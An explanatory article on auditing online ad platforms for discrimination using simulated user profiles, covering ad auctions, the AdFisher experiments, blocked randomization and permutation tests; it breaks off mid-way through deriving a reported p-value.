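# Testing Online Ad Systems for Discrimination with Simulated Users, and the Problem of Finding the Cause

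## How an online ad is chosen and what an outsider can see

Advertising platforms such as Google and Facebook choose ads for each person individually. Two people who open the same news page at the same moment will often see different ads, partly because of what the platform knows or guesses about their age, gender, location and the sites they have visited. When the ads are for jobs, housing or credit, the choice can affect who hears of an opportunity at all, and US law prohibits some kinds of discrimination in advertising in those areas.

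Outsiders cannot inspect the software that chooses ads, so researchers test it by experiment. One method uses simulated profiles, which are automated browsers or accounts that act as users. A researcher runs many profiles that are identical except for one attribute, such as the gender declared in the settings, and compares the ads they receive. In the best-known test of this kind, *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) found that Google showed ads for high-paid executive job coaching far more often to simulated men than to simulated women. They could not determine who had caused the difference. Attribution, which means establishing which party or mechanism produced a measured difference, is much harder than measuring the difference because of how an ad reaches a screen.

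### The parties

An ad on a newspaper's website involves a user, who reads the page; a publisher, here the newspaper, which sells ad space; an advertiser, who buys it; and an ad network, a company that places advertisers' ads in publishers' space. Many publishers leave ad placement entirely to the network and include its code in their pages. Because many other sites include the same code, the network can track a browser across them and build a profile of the person using it. At the time of the 2015 study, Google let users view and edit part of that profile, including their gender, on a page called Ad Settings.

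Facebook is publisher and network in one, and mainly sells space on its own site. The word "platform" covers both kinds of company.

Most ad slots have many would-be buyers, so whether a user sees a particular ad depends on which other advertisers wanted to reach that user and how much they would pay. The user never sees the ads that lost. The choice also depends on other users, because the platform predicts what one person will click from the recorded behavior of millions of others. *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018), a joint analysis by computer scientists and legal scholars, describes Google as the central player in its network, where every other party supplies inputs and Google's system determines their effect.

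### From the advertiser's settings to the screen

Suppose a college advertises an evening programming course on Facebook. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), a study of Facebook's ad system, divides what happens next into ad creation and ad delivery.

During ad creation, the college puts together the ad (headline, text, image and link) and selects an audience. It also states what it will pay, usually by picking an objective (views, clicks or sales), setting a budget and letting Facebook place the individual bids.

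The audience settings are the most detailed. The college can restrict its ad by age, gender or place. It can also choose among interests and other traits, of which Facebook offered more than 1,000 well-defined ones and hundreds of thousands of free-form ones at the time. It can upload names, addresses and dates of birth to reach specific people, or ask Facebook to find other users who resemble them.

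After Facebook reviews the ad, delivery begins. Each time a slot opens on a user's screen, the platform gathers the ads whose audience includes that user, runs an auction among them and shows the winner. The college takes no part in the individual auctions, but it gets running reports on how the ad is doing.

Targeting is the advertiser's choice of who may be shown an ad. Delivery is the platform's choice of which users within that audience are shown it. Either can leave one group out. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, an investigative news organization, used Facebook's targeting to run housing ads that explicitly excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Delivery can leave a group out even when the advertiser restricts nothing. If a college targets every adult in the country, its budget pays to reach only a small fraction of them, and the platform chooses which ones.

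The boundary between the two has become less sharp since those studies. *Advantage+ audience*, an instruction page for advertisers from Facebook's parent company, Meta, updated in June 2026, explains a feature that lets the delivery system search beyond the audience the advertiser described. Some constraints stay fixed, including location, minimum age, language and lists of excluded people, but Meta does not name gender among them. In the page's sample request, the advertiser enters an age range of 25 to 35 while the outer limits remain 18 and 65, so the system treats the narrower range as a preference rather than a limit. The feature is on by default when an advertiser leaves age, gender and interests at their standard values. Even someone who can read such a campaign's settings may be unable to say clearly whether the advertiser or the platform picked the audience.

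### The auction

In its simplest form the auction gives each competing ad a score and shows the ad with the highest one:

score = bid × predicted click rate

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a click. The predicted click rate is the platform's estimate of how likely this user is to click this ad. The platform multiplies the two because advertisers pay only when a user clicks. If the college pays $4 per click and one showing in a hundred leads to a click, each showing earns the platform 4 cents on average.

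In this example, with invented figures, the college competes with a shoe shop for two ad slots, one on a man's screen and one on a woman's.

| Ad | Bid per click | Predicted click rate, man | Score, man | Predicted click rate, woman | Score, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming course | $4.00 | 1.0% | 4.0 cents | 0.6% | 2.4 cents |
| Shoe shop | $1.00 | 3.0% | 3.0 cents | 3.0% | 3.0 cents |

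The man sees the course and the woman sees shoes. The college bid the same for both and never mentioned gender.

The course wins whenever its predicted click rate is above 0.75 percent, because $4.00 × 0.75 percent equals the shoe shop's 3 cents. Much closer predictions, such as 0.76 percent for the man and 0.74 percent for the woman, would therefore have produced the same two screens. Because each slot has only one winner, a tiny difference in an estimate can decide whether somebody sees an ad at all. Over thousands of slots the effect is usually smaller, because the rivals and their bids keep changing, and so does the score needed to win.

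A rival's bid could produce the same result. Suppose the platform predicts 1.0 percent for the course on both screens, but the shoe shop raises its bid to $1.50 for women only. On the woman's screen, shoes now score 4.5 cents and the course 4.0, so she sees shoes while he still sees the course. Someone looking only at the two screens could not tell whether the cause was the shoe shop's bid or, as before, different predictions about the course.

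*Discrimination through optimization* lists several other factors that real platforms use. A platform may skip an advertiser who has just reached the same user, may give weight to its estimate of an ad's relevance, and may hold back part of a budget to spread the spending over time. The study says the platforms do not document these practices well.

Their public descriptions do give the outline. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* deals with ads on other publishers' sites, the sort that the 2015 study collected. Google first runs an internal auction to decide which ads to submit, and those ads then enter further auctions. The ranking uses bids, campaign goals and a quality score. Google's *About Ad Rank*, which covers ads beside search results, names six factors:

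- the bid
- the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to, which can include the expected click rate
- minimum scores that an ad must reach
- how close the competition is
- the context of the search
- the expected effect of extras such as a phone number

"Context" includes the user's location, device and time of day, and "other user signals and attributes", which could cover a great deal. Because of the minimum scores, an ad can fail even when no rival beats it. In Google's example, seven advertisers score 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. If an ad needs at least 0 to appear anywhere on the page and at least 40 to appear at the top, the last three are not shown and only the first two appear at the top.

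Meta's current account is closer to the simple formula. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, updated in June 2026, the system calculates an "effective bid" from the advertiser's bid amount, its bidding strategy and the probability of getting the result the advertiser asked for, such as a click or an app installation. Meta's *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads* says that the system bids more for a showing when the predicted probability of that result is higher. So an advertiser who enters one value for everybody bids different amounts for different people.

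Most ads never receive a final score. Meta wrote in 2024 that Andromeda, its system for the first round of selection, cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand. Larger models then predict the value of each remaining ad to the user and to the advertiser, and choose which ones appear. If Andromeda eliminates the ad for the programming course for some users, the ad has not been outbid in the final round, but the college would see only that it reached few of those users. Meta (2026) also reports scaling its ad-ranking models to the size and complexity of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The formula uses the predicted click rate as a single number, but outsiders cannot see the enormous calculation that produces it.

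### What an outsider controls and sees

A researcher outside the platform can test this process by posing as a user, with simulated profiles, and recording which ads appear. The researcher can also pose as an advertiser, buy an ad, and read the platform's report on who was shown it.

A researcher posing as a user controls which pages the profile visits, which gender, age or interests it declares, and when and on what machine it runs. The researcher can see the ads shown, including their titles, links and frequency, and whatever the platform's settings page lists about the profile. The researcher can't see the advertisers' targeting settings, the bids, the predictions, or the ads that competed and lost. Datta and colleagues therefore treated the whole system apart from the user as a black box, which they could study only by varying the inputs and recording the outputs.

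A researcher who buys an ad sees a different part of the system and chooses the ad's targeting, content, budget, objective and timing. In 2019, Facebook showed advertisers how often it had displayed their ad, how many people it had reached and how many had clicked, with breakdowns by age, gender and region that updated while the ad ran. It gave no breakdown by race, so anyone studying race had to estimate it another way. Facebook also gave each ad a relevance score from 1 to 10, but the score summarized the match with the target audience as a whole. The researcher still couldn't see the predictions for individual users or rivals' bids.

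Datta and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, tried this second position on Google. They aimed a housing ad at interests that served as a proxy for being male, meaning that they were correlated with this protected attribute but distinct from it. The ad ran for about 24 hours, and Google reported more than 23,000 showings, 75 percent of them to men. A profile test could have detected that the ad was shown more to men, but not which interests the advertiser had picked.

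Neither method replaces the other. Simulated profiles can collect ads from many advertisers, including ones the researcher never thought to look for, but the users are not real. An ad the researcher buys reaches real people, but the figures cover only that ad.

### Two senses of "discrimination"

People who argue over these tests sometimes mean different things by "discrimination". In the descriptive sense, discrimination occurs when an attribute causes a change in the ads a person gets. Datta and colleagues use this definition for their experiments and point out that such discrimination is not always bad, since many people would be comfortable with men and women seeing different clothing ads. The definition does not require intent. In both versions of the auction between the college and the shoe shop, the woman missed the programming ad because of her gender, so both count as discrimination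 even though nobody intended to keep the ad from her.

Researchers cannot create people who differ only in gender. As stand-ins, they can change a profile's gender setting or send the profile to websites associated with one gender. A test of the setting can show only that the setting changes the ads.

The other sense is moral or legal, meaning that the treatment is unjust or unlawful. Datta and colleagues argue that no scientific study can demonstrate injustice, since measurements do not contain value judgments. They still judge their own result unjust, because encouraging men more than women toward high-paying jobs could widen the pay gap. They would call it unjust even if it arose only because an algorithm had learned that men were more likely to click.

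A defender of the platform would object to that last step, arguing that if fewer women click on an ad, showing it to fewer women wastes less of everybody's time. That argument has some force for shoe ads. For job or course ads, it doesn't account for the women who would have clicked, 6 in every 1,000 in the example above. They miss the ad because of an estimate based on how other women behaved.

Unlawful discrimination is a still narrower category, because each statute covers only certain kinds of ads and companies. Datta and colleagues, three of whom had run the original experiment, concluded in 2018 that the coaching ads did not appear to have broken any law.

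## Creating matched profiles that differ in one attribute

A profile test compares two groups of simulated profiles that start out alike and then differ in one attribute, such as declared gender. For their 2015 study, Datta and colleagues wrote AdFisher, a program that automates the whole test.

### From a fresh browser to a set of ads

AdFisher starts each profile from a fresh copy of the Firefox browser, with no history or cookies (small files that websites leave in a browser to recognize it later). All the profiles run on one machine, so they share an operating system, a location and an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), any of which can affect the ads. Balebako, Leon and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Privacy Tools for Limiting Behavioral Advertising*, took more care to keep such conditions the same. They gave each test its own virtual machine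 (a simulated computer inside a real one), made the machines identical, and routed them all through one connection so that their traffic reached outside networks from a single IP address.

AdFisher then assigns each profile to a group at random, because even ten copies of the same browser are not quite identical. The operating system decides which of them acts first, and a browser that loads a page a moment earlier might get an ad that the next one misses. If the first five browsers were always the "women", an effect of launch order would look like an effect of gender. Random assignment turns such differences into noise, which tends to even out over many profiles.

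AdFisher then gives each group its treatment. In the gender tests, it opened Google's Ad Settings page and set half the profiles to female and half to male. In other tests, one group visited a list of websites while the other waited. No profile starts collecting ads until every profile in the batch has finished its treatment. Otherwise one group would start earlier, and the available ads might change before the other group started.

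After the treatment, all the profiles do the same things. To look like job seekers, the profiles in four of the five gender tests all visited the 100 employment websites ranked highest by Alexa, a service that measured web traffic. A difference in the ads therefore could not come from only one group having looked for work.

Finally, each profile opens a news site and records the ads. By default, AdFisher reloads the page ten times, five seconds apart. Only five of the 20 leading news sites the researchers considered showed text ads from Google. The researchers mostly used the Times of India, which showed five ads per page, so a profile could collect up to 50. A general news site works well because its readers have little in common and the ads are less likely to match the subject of the page.

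The profiles never clicked on an ad, since a click could have cost the advertiser several dollars. Advertisers may still have paid to show some of the ads. Datta and colleagues estimated the total at about $400 for 21 experiments, which used 17,370 profiles and collected more than 600,000 ads.

### Ways to signal an attribute

A browser has no gender, so the researcher has to give the platform some sign of one. The sign can be a declared setting, a series of website visits, or a name, and each changes something different.

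Declaring a trait on a platform's settings page is quick and changes a single entry in the platform's records. Datta and colleagues chose this method for gender because they saw no other way to send a clear signal. But *Adscape* (Barford, Canadi and colleagues, 2014), a large survey of display ads, points out that only the ad network where the researcher enters the trait will recognize it. Other companies that help choose the ad may have no information about the profile.

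A profile's gender setting doesn't capture the long record of searches, purchases and visits in a real user's browser, some of which is correlated with gender. Testing the setting alone can therefore understate or overstate the differences between the ads that real men and women see. If an advertiser targets readers of certain magazines and ignores the gender setting, real men and women may see different ads while two blank profiles with different settings are shown the same ones. But the setting may also have more effect in a blank profile, where the platform has little other information, than in a real user's profile with years of history.

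Still, the gender entry matches how most people describe themselves. Reitinger, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time*, collected the settings pages of 158 US volunteers in late 2022 and compared Google's label with each person's own answer. The label was right for 90 of 92 women and 55 of 56 men, but for none of the four non-binary participants. An earlier study, using data from 2016, had found Google's gender labels no more than about 75 percent accurate. The 2022 volunteers were signed in to Google accounts, and some may have told Google their gender. So a profile set to female has the label that most women in that small sample had, but none of the history that usually comes with it.

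Visits to websites give a profile some history, but the process is slow. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) measured how long Google took to infer a gender from browsing. They randomly assigned one of two browsers to the 100 websites Alexa ranked highest for women and the other to the 100 it ranked highest for men. Each browser spent three minutes on a site and checked the Ad Settings page before going to the next. A round of 100 sites took about five and a half hours, followed by two hours of idling. Google listed a gender for both browsers during the fifth round, after 30 hours and 19 minutes for the one on the women's sites and 30 hours and 12 minutes for the other.

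This is a rough guide to the time needed, because there was only one browser per gender. The two labels appeared within seven minutes of each other, so Google may have updated the entry on a schedule instead of waiting for enough evidence, but two browsers are too few to tell. Either way, the delay is a problem for experimenters. The main AdFisher test of job ads, run in May 2014, used 100 batches of profiles and took only 45 hours because setting a gender takes moments. If each batch had needed 30 hours of browsing, and the batches had run one after another, the browsing alone would have taken more than four months.

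Visiting a site also links the profile to topics the researcher did not choose. Datta and colleagues call this "profile contamination", a term they take from Barford and colleagues. A site popular with women may also be about cooking, Texas, or small children, and an ad network can respond to any of these.

Profiles may see different ads for reasons other than the attribute being tested. In one AdFisher experiment, half the profiles visited the top 100 websites about disability while the other half waited. Google then listed interests for the first group on the Ad Settings page, but none was directly related to disability. The two ads most typical of that group, for wheelchairs and mobility aids, appeared 1,076 times, and the profiles that had waited never saw them. Both ads led to abilitiesexpo.com, which was one of the 100 sites. Datta and colleagues suspected remarketing, in which an advertiser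 pays to show ads to people who have already visited its site. If so, the visit to that one site may explain the ads, without any contribution from the other 99.

They suspected the same in an experiment with websites about substance abuse. Ads for a rehabilitation center called Watershed made up 16 percent of the ads shown to the treated profiles, which had visited Watershed's site. The other group saw none. Someone who visits such sites has reason to object to this, whatever the mechanism. But the result is weak evidence about how Google treats people with an addiction, because the profiles had only visited some pages.

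In that experiment, the Ad Settings page stayed empty for all 500 treated profiles, although their ads had changed. Barford and colleagues used the page to check which interests their profiles had acquired. An entry there shows that the visits registered, but visits can also change the ads without producing an entry.

Contamination continues while the researcher collects ads, because every page a profile opens adds to its record. Barford and colleagues dealt with this by saving a copy of each finished profile, including its cookies, and starting every repetition from that copy. This restores the data stored in the browser but does not erase anything the ad network has kept on its own servers.

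On services that require an account, the user's name can signal the attribute being tested, much as the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney signaled race by searching for names associated with Black and white Americans. But a name usually signals more than one attribute. "Ethel" suggests an older woman, and many names suggest an ethnicity or a social class. If every female account is called Ethel, the researcher is testing age as well as gender. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), whose accounts were run by language models, reduces this risk by drawing names at random from a list of 100 for each type of user, which a model generated to fit the account's gender and other traits. This limits the influence of any single name, but not of associations shared by the names the model generates for women. The account's gender entry changed together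 with the name, so a difference between male and female accounts would reflect the combined effect of both.

### Why the profile is the unit, and a single ad is not

In an experiment, the unit is the thing that receives a treatment, which here is the profile. Ten profiles can easily collect 500 ads, but the experiment still has only ten units, because the researcher assigned a gender ten times. Google as a whole cannot be the unit, because a comparison needs at least two units and there is only one Google.

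The ads that one browser receives also resemble each other. Tschantz and colleagues started two browsers at the same time and had each reload a page of the Chicago Tribune 200 times, once a minute. Each browser got certain kinds of ads for a while and then switched to other kinds, as if Google were moving it between pools of ads. Two browsers with identical histories could therefore be in different pools for half an hour. A researcher who counted each ad separately would then find dozens of differences that all came from one switch.

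Tschantz and colleagues also measured how often this mistake gives a false alarm. They repeatedly compared two groups of five browsers that had received no treatment, so any significant difference was a false alarm. By the usual standard, about one comparison in 20 should look significant by chance. The chi-squared test, a common test that they applied with each ad as a unit, gave 12 false alarms, while three methods that treated each browser as a unit gave one each.

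Separate browsers are not fully independent. Tschantz and colleagues tested for cross-unit effects, which occur when one profile changes what another is shown. In each of ten rounds, a new browser visited car websites and then collected ads from the Times of India. In five randomly chosen rounds, seven other browsers collected ads from the same page at the same time. Three of these had also visited the car sites, and four had waited. The browsers shared no cookies or stored data.

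The browsers that ran alone received 37 different ads, and those that ran in company received 25. The researchers repeated the experiment three times, twice with 20 rounds, and the difference always went the same way:

| Rounds | Different ads, browser alone | Different ads, browser in parallel with seven others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 25 |
| 10 | 46 | 33 |
| 20 | 58 | 47 |
| 20 | 57 | 52 |

The gap shrinks from about a third to less than a tenth, and the experiment does not explain it. The browsers shared an internet connection, which Google could have noticed. They also drew on the same advertisers' budgets, so an ad shown to one browser may have left less money for the next. Tschantz and colleagues argued that anyone who wants to use a method that assumes independent profiles has to justify that assumption, and that these results make it hard to do so. Their argument did not depend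 on the gap being statistically significant.

A profile test can remain valid despite cross-unit effects if the researcher concludes only that the treatment made some difference. Suppose that gender has no influence on the ads, but the browsers affect which ads the others receive. Because the researcher assigned the genders at random, these effects are as likely to fall on the male profiles as on the female ones. A permutation test accounts for this by reshuffling the group labels to see how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large as the one observed.

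The size of the difference is less reliable, because profiles run side by side can compete for the same ads. Suppose an advertiser's budget covers 20 more showings this hour, and the platform slightly favors men. Five male and five female profiles compete for those showings, and the male profiles get 16 of them. If the female profiles had been browsing without the male ones, they might have received all 20. The test would correctly detect that gender mattered, but the four-to-one ratio would partly result from running the profiles side by side.

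### Blocks

Running the profiles one at a time would avoid the crowding, but then they would be shown different ads, because campaigns start, stop and run out of money. Running them all at once takes more computing power than most researchers have. The hardware and network available to Datta and colleagues could handle ten profiles at a time, too few to reveal a subtle effect.

AdFisher ran its profiles in blocks, which are batches of near-identical profiles that run at the same time. The researcher compares profiles only within a block. AdFisher ran one block of ten profiles after another, randomly splitting each block into two groups. The main gender test used 100 blocks, or 1,000 profiles.

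Profiles should be compared only within the same block, as an example with invented figures shows. On Monday, an ad appears ten times to each male profile and four times to each female profile. By Tuesday the campaign is nearly over, and the figures fall to three and one. Comparing a woman from Monday with a man from Tuesday would suggest that women saw the ad more, although men saw it more on both days. If every block contains five profiles of each gender, both groups are equally exposed to a busy Monday. The permutation test also reshuffles labels only within a block.

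Even profiles in the same block can get out of sync. Balebako and colleagues used a central server to start their virtual machines together. Most sets of tests finished within a minute of each other, but the largest gap was three minutes.

### Earlier designs

AdFisher's approach grew out of experiments that used fewer profiles and mostly lacked a statistical test. In *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems* (2010), Guha, Cheng and Francis used three profiles because two identical profiles rarely get identical ads. Two were controls that behaved identically, and the third differed in the attribute under study. The difference between the two controls' ads measured the ordinary turnover in ads. If the third profile's ads differed from a control's by much more than that, Guha and colleagues concluded that the attribute had probably changed the ads.

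To compare two profiles, they counted how many page loads had included each ad and took the logarithm of each count, so that a few very frequent ads would not dominate. This gives a list of numbers for each profile, A and B, and the comparison is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, so that a profile does not score higher just because it was shown more ads. A value of 1 means that the profiles were shown the same ads in the same proportions, and 0 means that they had no ads in common.

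Guha and colleagues also worked out how many times to reload a page. More than 80 percent of the different ads in their experiment appeared within seven loads, and after about ten loads most of the change came from new ads entering circulation. Balebako and colleagues therefore visited each page seven times.

The method could find differences that nobody had thought to look for. On Facebook, Guha and colleagues set up profiles for straight and gay men and women. According to The Advocate's *Gay Facebook Ads Reveal Privacy Issue* (2010), 66 ads went only to the gay men's profiles, and half of those never mentioned the word "gay". A search for ads with obviously gay themes would have missed one that promoted a nursing degree at a medical college in Florida. A man who clicked on it would not have known that he was revealing his sexual orientation to the college.

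The weakness was having only three profiles. Tschantz and colleagues point out that three profiles can fill three roles in only six ways, so even the most striking result could arise by chance at least one time in six. The usual threshold for significance is one in 20. Collecting more ads from the same three profiles does not lower the one-in-six minimum.

Wills and Tatar (2012) relied more on the content of the ads. They posed as visitors with various interests, which they signaled to Google by searching for words on other websites, and used each browser for several sessions over a week. They looked for ads that matched an interest but not the page they appeared on. In one comparison, they calculated the percentage of sessions with such an ad for browsers that had shown the interest and for browsers that had not.

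Keeping browsers running for a week helped because Google took more than a day to list a gender in the later test. Reading the ads also gave a better idea of how Google used the information than a similarity score could, but it required judging how surprising an ad was. Wills and Tatar saw the ad "LGBT for Obama" on an online dictionary and found it suspicious. They also saw many ads for New York City after setting a profile's location there, but drew no conclusion because New York is a popular subject and they had nothing to compare the ads with.

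Tschantz and colleagues later checked both judgments against 397,361 ads from their own experiments. Only 30 contained a word such as "gay" or "LGBT", while 2,028 mentioned New York, even though their server was not near the city. Wills and Tatar were right to treat the two differently, but ads collected from other people's browsers at other times are a makeshift control group.

Later experiments assigned profiles to groups at random. In a test of car ads, Tschantz and colleagues ran ten browsers at once and randomly chose five to visit car websites while the other five waited. They then compared the ads using an adapted form of Guha and colleagues' similarity measure. With ten browsers in two equal groups, the most extreme result has a 1 in 126 probability of occurring by chance, instead of 1 in 6. The difference was significant in 18 of 20 runs. AdFisher then organized the profiles into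 blocks, which raised their number from ten to 1,000 and made much subtler differences detectable.

### What can go wrong

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only until the treatment begins. After that, anything that happens to one group and not the other can be mistaken for an effect of the attribute. For example, when one group visits 100 websites while the other waits, the groups differ both in the subject matter they have seen and in whether they have browsed at all. To check for this, Datta and colleagues repeated the substance-abuse experiment but had every profile first visit the ten most popular websites in the US. The Watershed ads still went only to the treated group. If the ads had disappeared, browsing in general would have been the likelier explanation.

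Lost profiles are harder to correct for. The 2026 audit planned 1,120 accounts, but verification failures during sign-up left it with 826. Losing a quarter of the accounts makes a test less sensitive, which is tolerable. Uneven losses are more serious. If a platform rejects certain names more often, for example, the remaining accounts are no longer a random division of the original set. Unequal numbers of remaining accounts in the two groups are a warning sign, so *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* reports its numbers separately for each condition.

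A profile can also keep running but collect no ads. In one run of the car experiment, two browsers recorded no ads, and both were among the five that had visited the car sites. Counting the ads for each profile reveals this problem, which a group total can hide.

Traces of an earlier run will show up as ads on that run's subject. Balebako and colleagues deleted cookies and other stored data after each visit, then checked whether words from one topic appeared in the ads shown during later topics. None did, which suggested that Google was not recognizing the machines in some other way, such as by their shared IP address.

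Automation may change which ads appear. Barford and colleagues warn that an ad network may classify a browser as a bot if it visits the same page too many times, and then show it only a limited selection. If both groups see little variety in ads, this may be the reason, but the page may also have few advertisers. Because both groups are automated in the same way, the network's reaction would not create a false difference between them, but it could hide a real difference or produce one that ordinary users never encounter.

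Researchers sometimes find no effect because of the page they chose to collect ads from. Before they settled on the Times of India, Tschantz and colleagues collected ads from Fox News, which also used Google's advertising, and found no effects there. A small trial with a treatment that ought to matter, such as visits to car sites, shows whether the ads on a page depend on the profile at all. Without such a trial, a finding of "no difference" between men and women may only mean that the page shows everybody the same ads.

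The opposite kind of trial gives both groups the same treatment. If the groups differ more often than chance would explain, something is wrong with the units or with how the groups are run. This trial cannot detect faults in the treatment itself, such as a list of women's websites that happens to include a shop that shows its past visitors ads on other sites.

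## Testing whether the two groups saw different ads

After the last block, the researcher has a list of ads for every profile. Even identical profiles rarely get identical ads, so the researcher has to test whether the male and female lists differ by more than chance would explain. AdFisher trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to tell a profile's gender setting from its ads. It then tests the classifier on profiles that were not used in training.

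### Turning ads into counts

AdFisher converts each profile's ads into a row of numbers, with one column for every different ad in the experiment. Two ads count as the same if they have the same title and displayed web address (URL). Guha and colleagues had recommended comparing these parts because the rest of an ad is less stable. Datta and colleagues also tried counting URLs alone, and counting the words in the ads after removing endings such as "ing", but titles and URLs together gave consistently good results.

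The classifier uses logistic regression, a standard method that gives each ad a weight. It multiplies each of a profile's counts by the weight for that ad and adds up the results. If the total is positive, it predicts one group, and if the total is negative, the other. Here is an example with invented figures, where a positive total means "male":

| Ad | Times shown to profile A | Times shown to profile B | Weight |
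|---|---|---|---|
| Truck parts | 4 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Nursing course | 0 | 3 | −0.4 |
| Credit card | 2 | 2 | +0.1 |

Profile A scores 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2, so the classifier labels it male. Profile B scores 3 × (−0.4) + 2 × 0.1 = −1.0, so the classifier labels it female.

During training, the software looks for weights that correctly label as many training profiles as possible. These weights can fit the training profiles too closely. For example, if only one profile saw a certain ad, a large weight on that ad would label that profile correctly but be useless for any other. AdFisher therefore adds a penalty that grows with the square of each weight, so training keeps a weight large only if it helps label many profiles. To set the strength of the penalty, AdFisher divides the training data into ten parts, trains on nine, checks the result on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been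 used for checking.

With a classifier, researchers don't have to know beforehand which ads to look for. When Latanya Sweeney compared the ads shown with Black and white names, she had to work out herself that the key difference was ads suggesting an arrest record. AdFisher can find such a difference automatically.

### Why AdFisher sets aside a tenth of the profiles

A program that searches through hundreds of ads will always find some that went mostly to one group. Suppose an experiment collects 1,000 different ads and gender affects none of them. If the researcher tests each ad separately at the usual threshold of one in 20, about 50 will look significant. A classifier can be even more misleading, because it can combine many small chance differences into a rule that fits the training profiles almost perfectly.

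AdFisher avoids this by training a classifier on the first 90 percent of the data and testing it on the last 10 percent. In an experiment with 100 blocks of ten profiles, the classifier learns from 900 profiles and then labels the other 100. An accidental pattern in the first 900 doesn't help it label the last 100, because the researcher assigned genders to those 100 in separate random draws. If gender made no difference to the ads, the classifier should label about half of them correctly. The search through hundreds of patterns uses only the training data, and the researcher tests just one hypothesis on the remaining profiles, that this classifier does better than guessing.

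This protection is lost if the researcher sees a disappointing result, adjusts the classifier and tests it again on the same 100 profiles, because the researcher is then searching for patterns in the test data. Datta and colleagues analyzed each set of test data once.

Splitting the data can also make the researcher miss a real difference, though it cannot produce a false one. The test profiles all come from the end of the run, so if an advertiser's campaign finishes on the first day, the classifier may learn to recognize an ad that no test profile receives.

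A researcher who already knows what to count can skip the training. Datta and colleagues tested whether Google respected a request to see fewer dating ads. They gave all the profiles an interest in dating, then removed it from half of them on the Ad Settings page. They counted the ads containing "dating", "romance" or "relationship". The profiles with the interest removed received 34, and the others received 109. Because no blocks were needed for training, all ten could go into the test. The difference was barely significant after an adjustment for related tests (p = 0.0456).

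### The permutation test

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. AdFisher calculates it using a test statistic, a single number that is large when the groups differ. This statistic is the number of test profiles that the classifier labels correctly.

The permutation test then compares this number with the numbers that other random assignments would have given. If gender had no effect, each profile would have received the same ads under either setting. The researcher can therefore swap the gender labels on paper, leave the ads and the classifier's guesses as they are, and count the correct guesses again. The p-value is the share of such reshuffles that do at least as well as the real labels. For k blocks of m profiles each, Datta and colleagues write it as

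p = (1 / (m!)^k) × Σ I[s(y) ≤ s(a(y))]

Here y is the set of recorded results, s(y) is the number of correct guesses, and a is a reshuffle that keeps every profile in its own block. The sum runs over all such reshuffles. I[…] is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each block has m! possible orderings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1), so k blocks have (m!)^k.

Suppose there are two test blocks of four profiles, each with two men and two women. There are six ways to choose which two of four profiles are the women, so the two blocks together allow 6 × 6 = 36 assignments. (The formula counts 4! × 4! = 576 orderings, but each assignment appears 16 times among them, so the proportions are the same.) Suppose also that the classifier labels two profiles in each block as women. Within a block, one of the six assignments then agrees with all four guesses, four agree with two of them,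 and one agrees with none. For both blocks together, this gives:

| Correct guesses | Number of assignments |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 |

If the classifier got all eight right, only the real assignment does as well, so p = 1/36, or about 0.028, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If it confused one man with one woman in the second block, it got six right. Of the 36 possible assignments, one gives eight correct guesses and eight give six, so chance alone would produce a score of six or more a quarter of the time (p = 9/36, or 0.25).

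If the researcher ignored the blocks, they would count 70 ways to choose which four of the eight profiles are women, and a perfect score would have p = 1/70. This would be wrong because 34 of those assignments put unequal numbers of women in the two blocks and could never have occurred.

The real assignment counts as one of the possible assignments, so p can never be smaller than 1 divided by the total. For example, Guha and colleagues' three profiles allow 3! = 6 assignments, so the minimum p is 1/6. Ten test blocks of ten profiles allow 252^10 assignments, or about 10^24.

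### Why the ads and profiles need not be independent

Many common tests assume that observations are independent. Neither ads nor profiles are independent, but the permutation test is still valid because its probabilities come from the researcher's random assignment. If gender has no effect, every assignment would have produced the same ads, no matter how the profiles affected one another.

The choice of test can change the p-value by many orders of magnitude. Tschantz and colleagues tested car ads with ten browsers in two groups of five. For the first run, the chi-squared test, with each ad as a unit, gave a p-value of about 3 × 10^−33. The permutation test, using a count of ads with words such as "BMW", gave 0.004, or 1/252, which is the lowest value possible with ten browsers in two equal groups. The effect was probably real, but the chi-squared result greatly overstates the evidence for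 it.

The test is valid for any test statistic, but a poor choice can keep it from detecting a real difference. When Tschantz and colleagues counted the ads that contained a car word, 18 of the 20 runs showed a significant difference. When they recorded only whether each browser had seen at least one such ad, none did. They recommend a small pilot study to find a good statistic. Trying several on the same data and reporting the best would raise the risk of a false positive.

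The permutation test checks the hypothesis that the treatment changed nothing for any unit. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (2026) explains that this is stricter than the hypothesis that the average effect was zero. Suppose setting the gender to female brings half the profiles more job ads and the other half fewer by the same amount. The average effect is zero, but the stricter hypothesis is false, and a suitable statistic could detect this. A small p-value is therefore evidence that gender changed some profile's ads. The researcher has to look at the ads to learn in which direction and by how much.

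### Where the figure 0.0000053 comes from

No computer can go through all 252^10 assignments, so AdFisher draws a million at random. In the main gender test, the classifier labeled 93 of the 100 test profiles correctly. Datta and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.0000053 before correcting for other tests, which is the value that results when none of the million reshuffles does as well as the real labels.

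Zero out of a million does not mean that the p-value is zero. Some assignments that match or beat the result must exist, since the real one does, and the sample may simply have missed them. AdFisher therefore reports the upper end of a 99 percent confidence interval for the true p-value. Such an interval leaves half a percent on either side, so the upper end is the value of p at which a million draws would all miss with a probability of 0.005:

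(1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.005

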